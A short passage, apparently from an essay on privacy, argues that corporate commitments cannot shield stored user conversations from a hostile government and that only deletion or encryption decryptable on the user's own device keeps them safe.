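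Commitments have the same limit, because a hostile official who can't turn a fingerprint into a record can still threaten the company that has the record. If the record contains users' conversations, the official could find out which people had asked about emigrating or organising a strike. To keep these conversations from a future government, a company has to delete them or store them so that only the user's own device can decrypt them.
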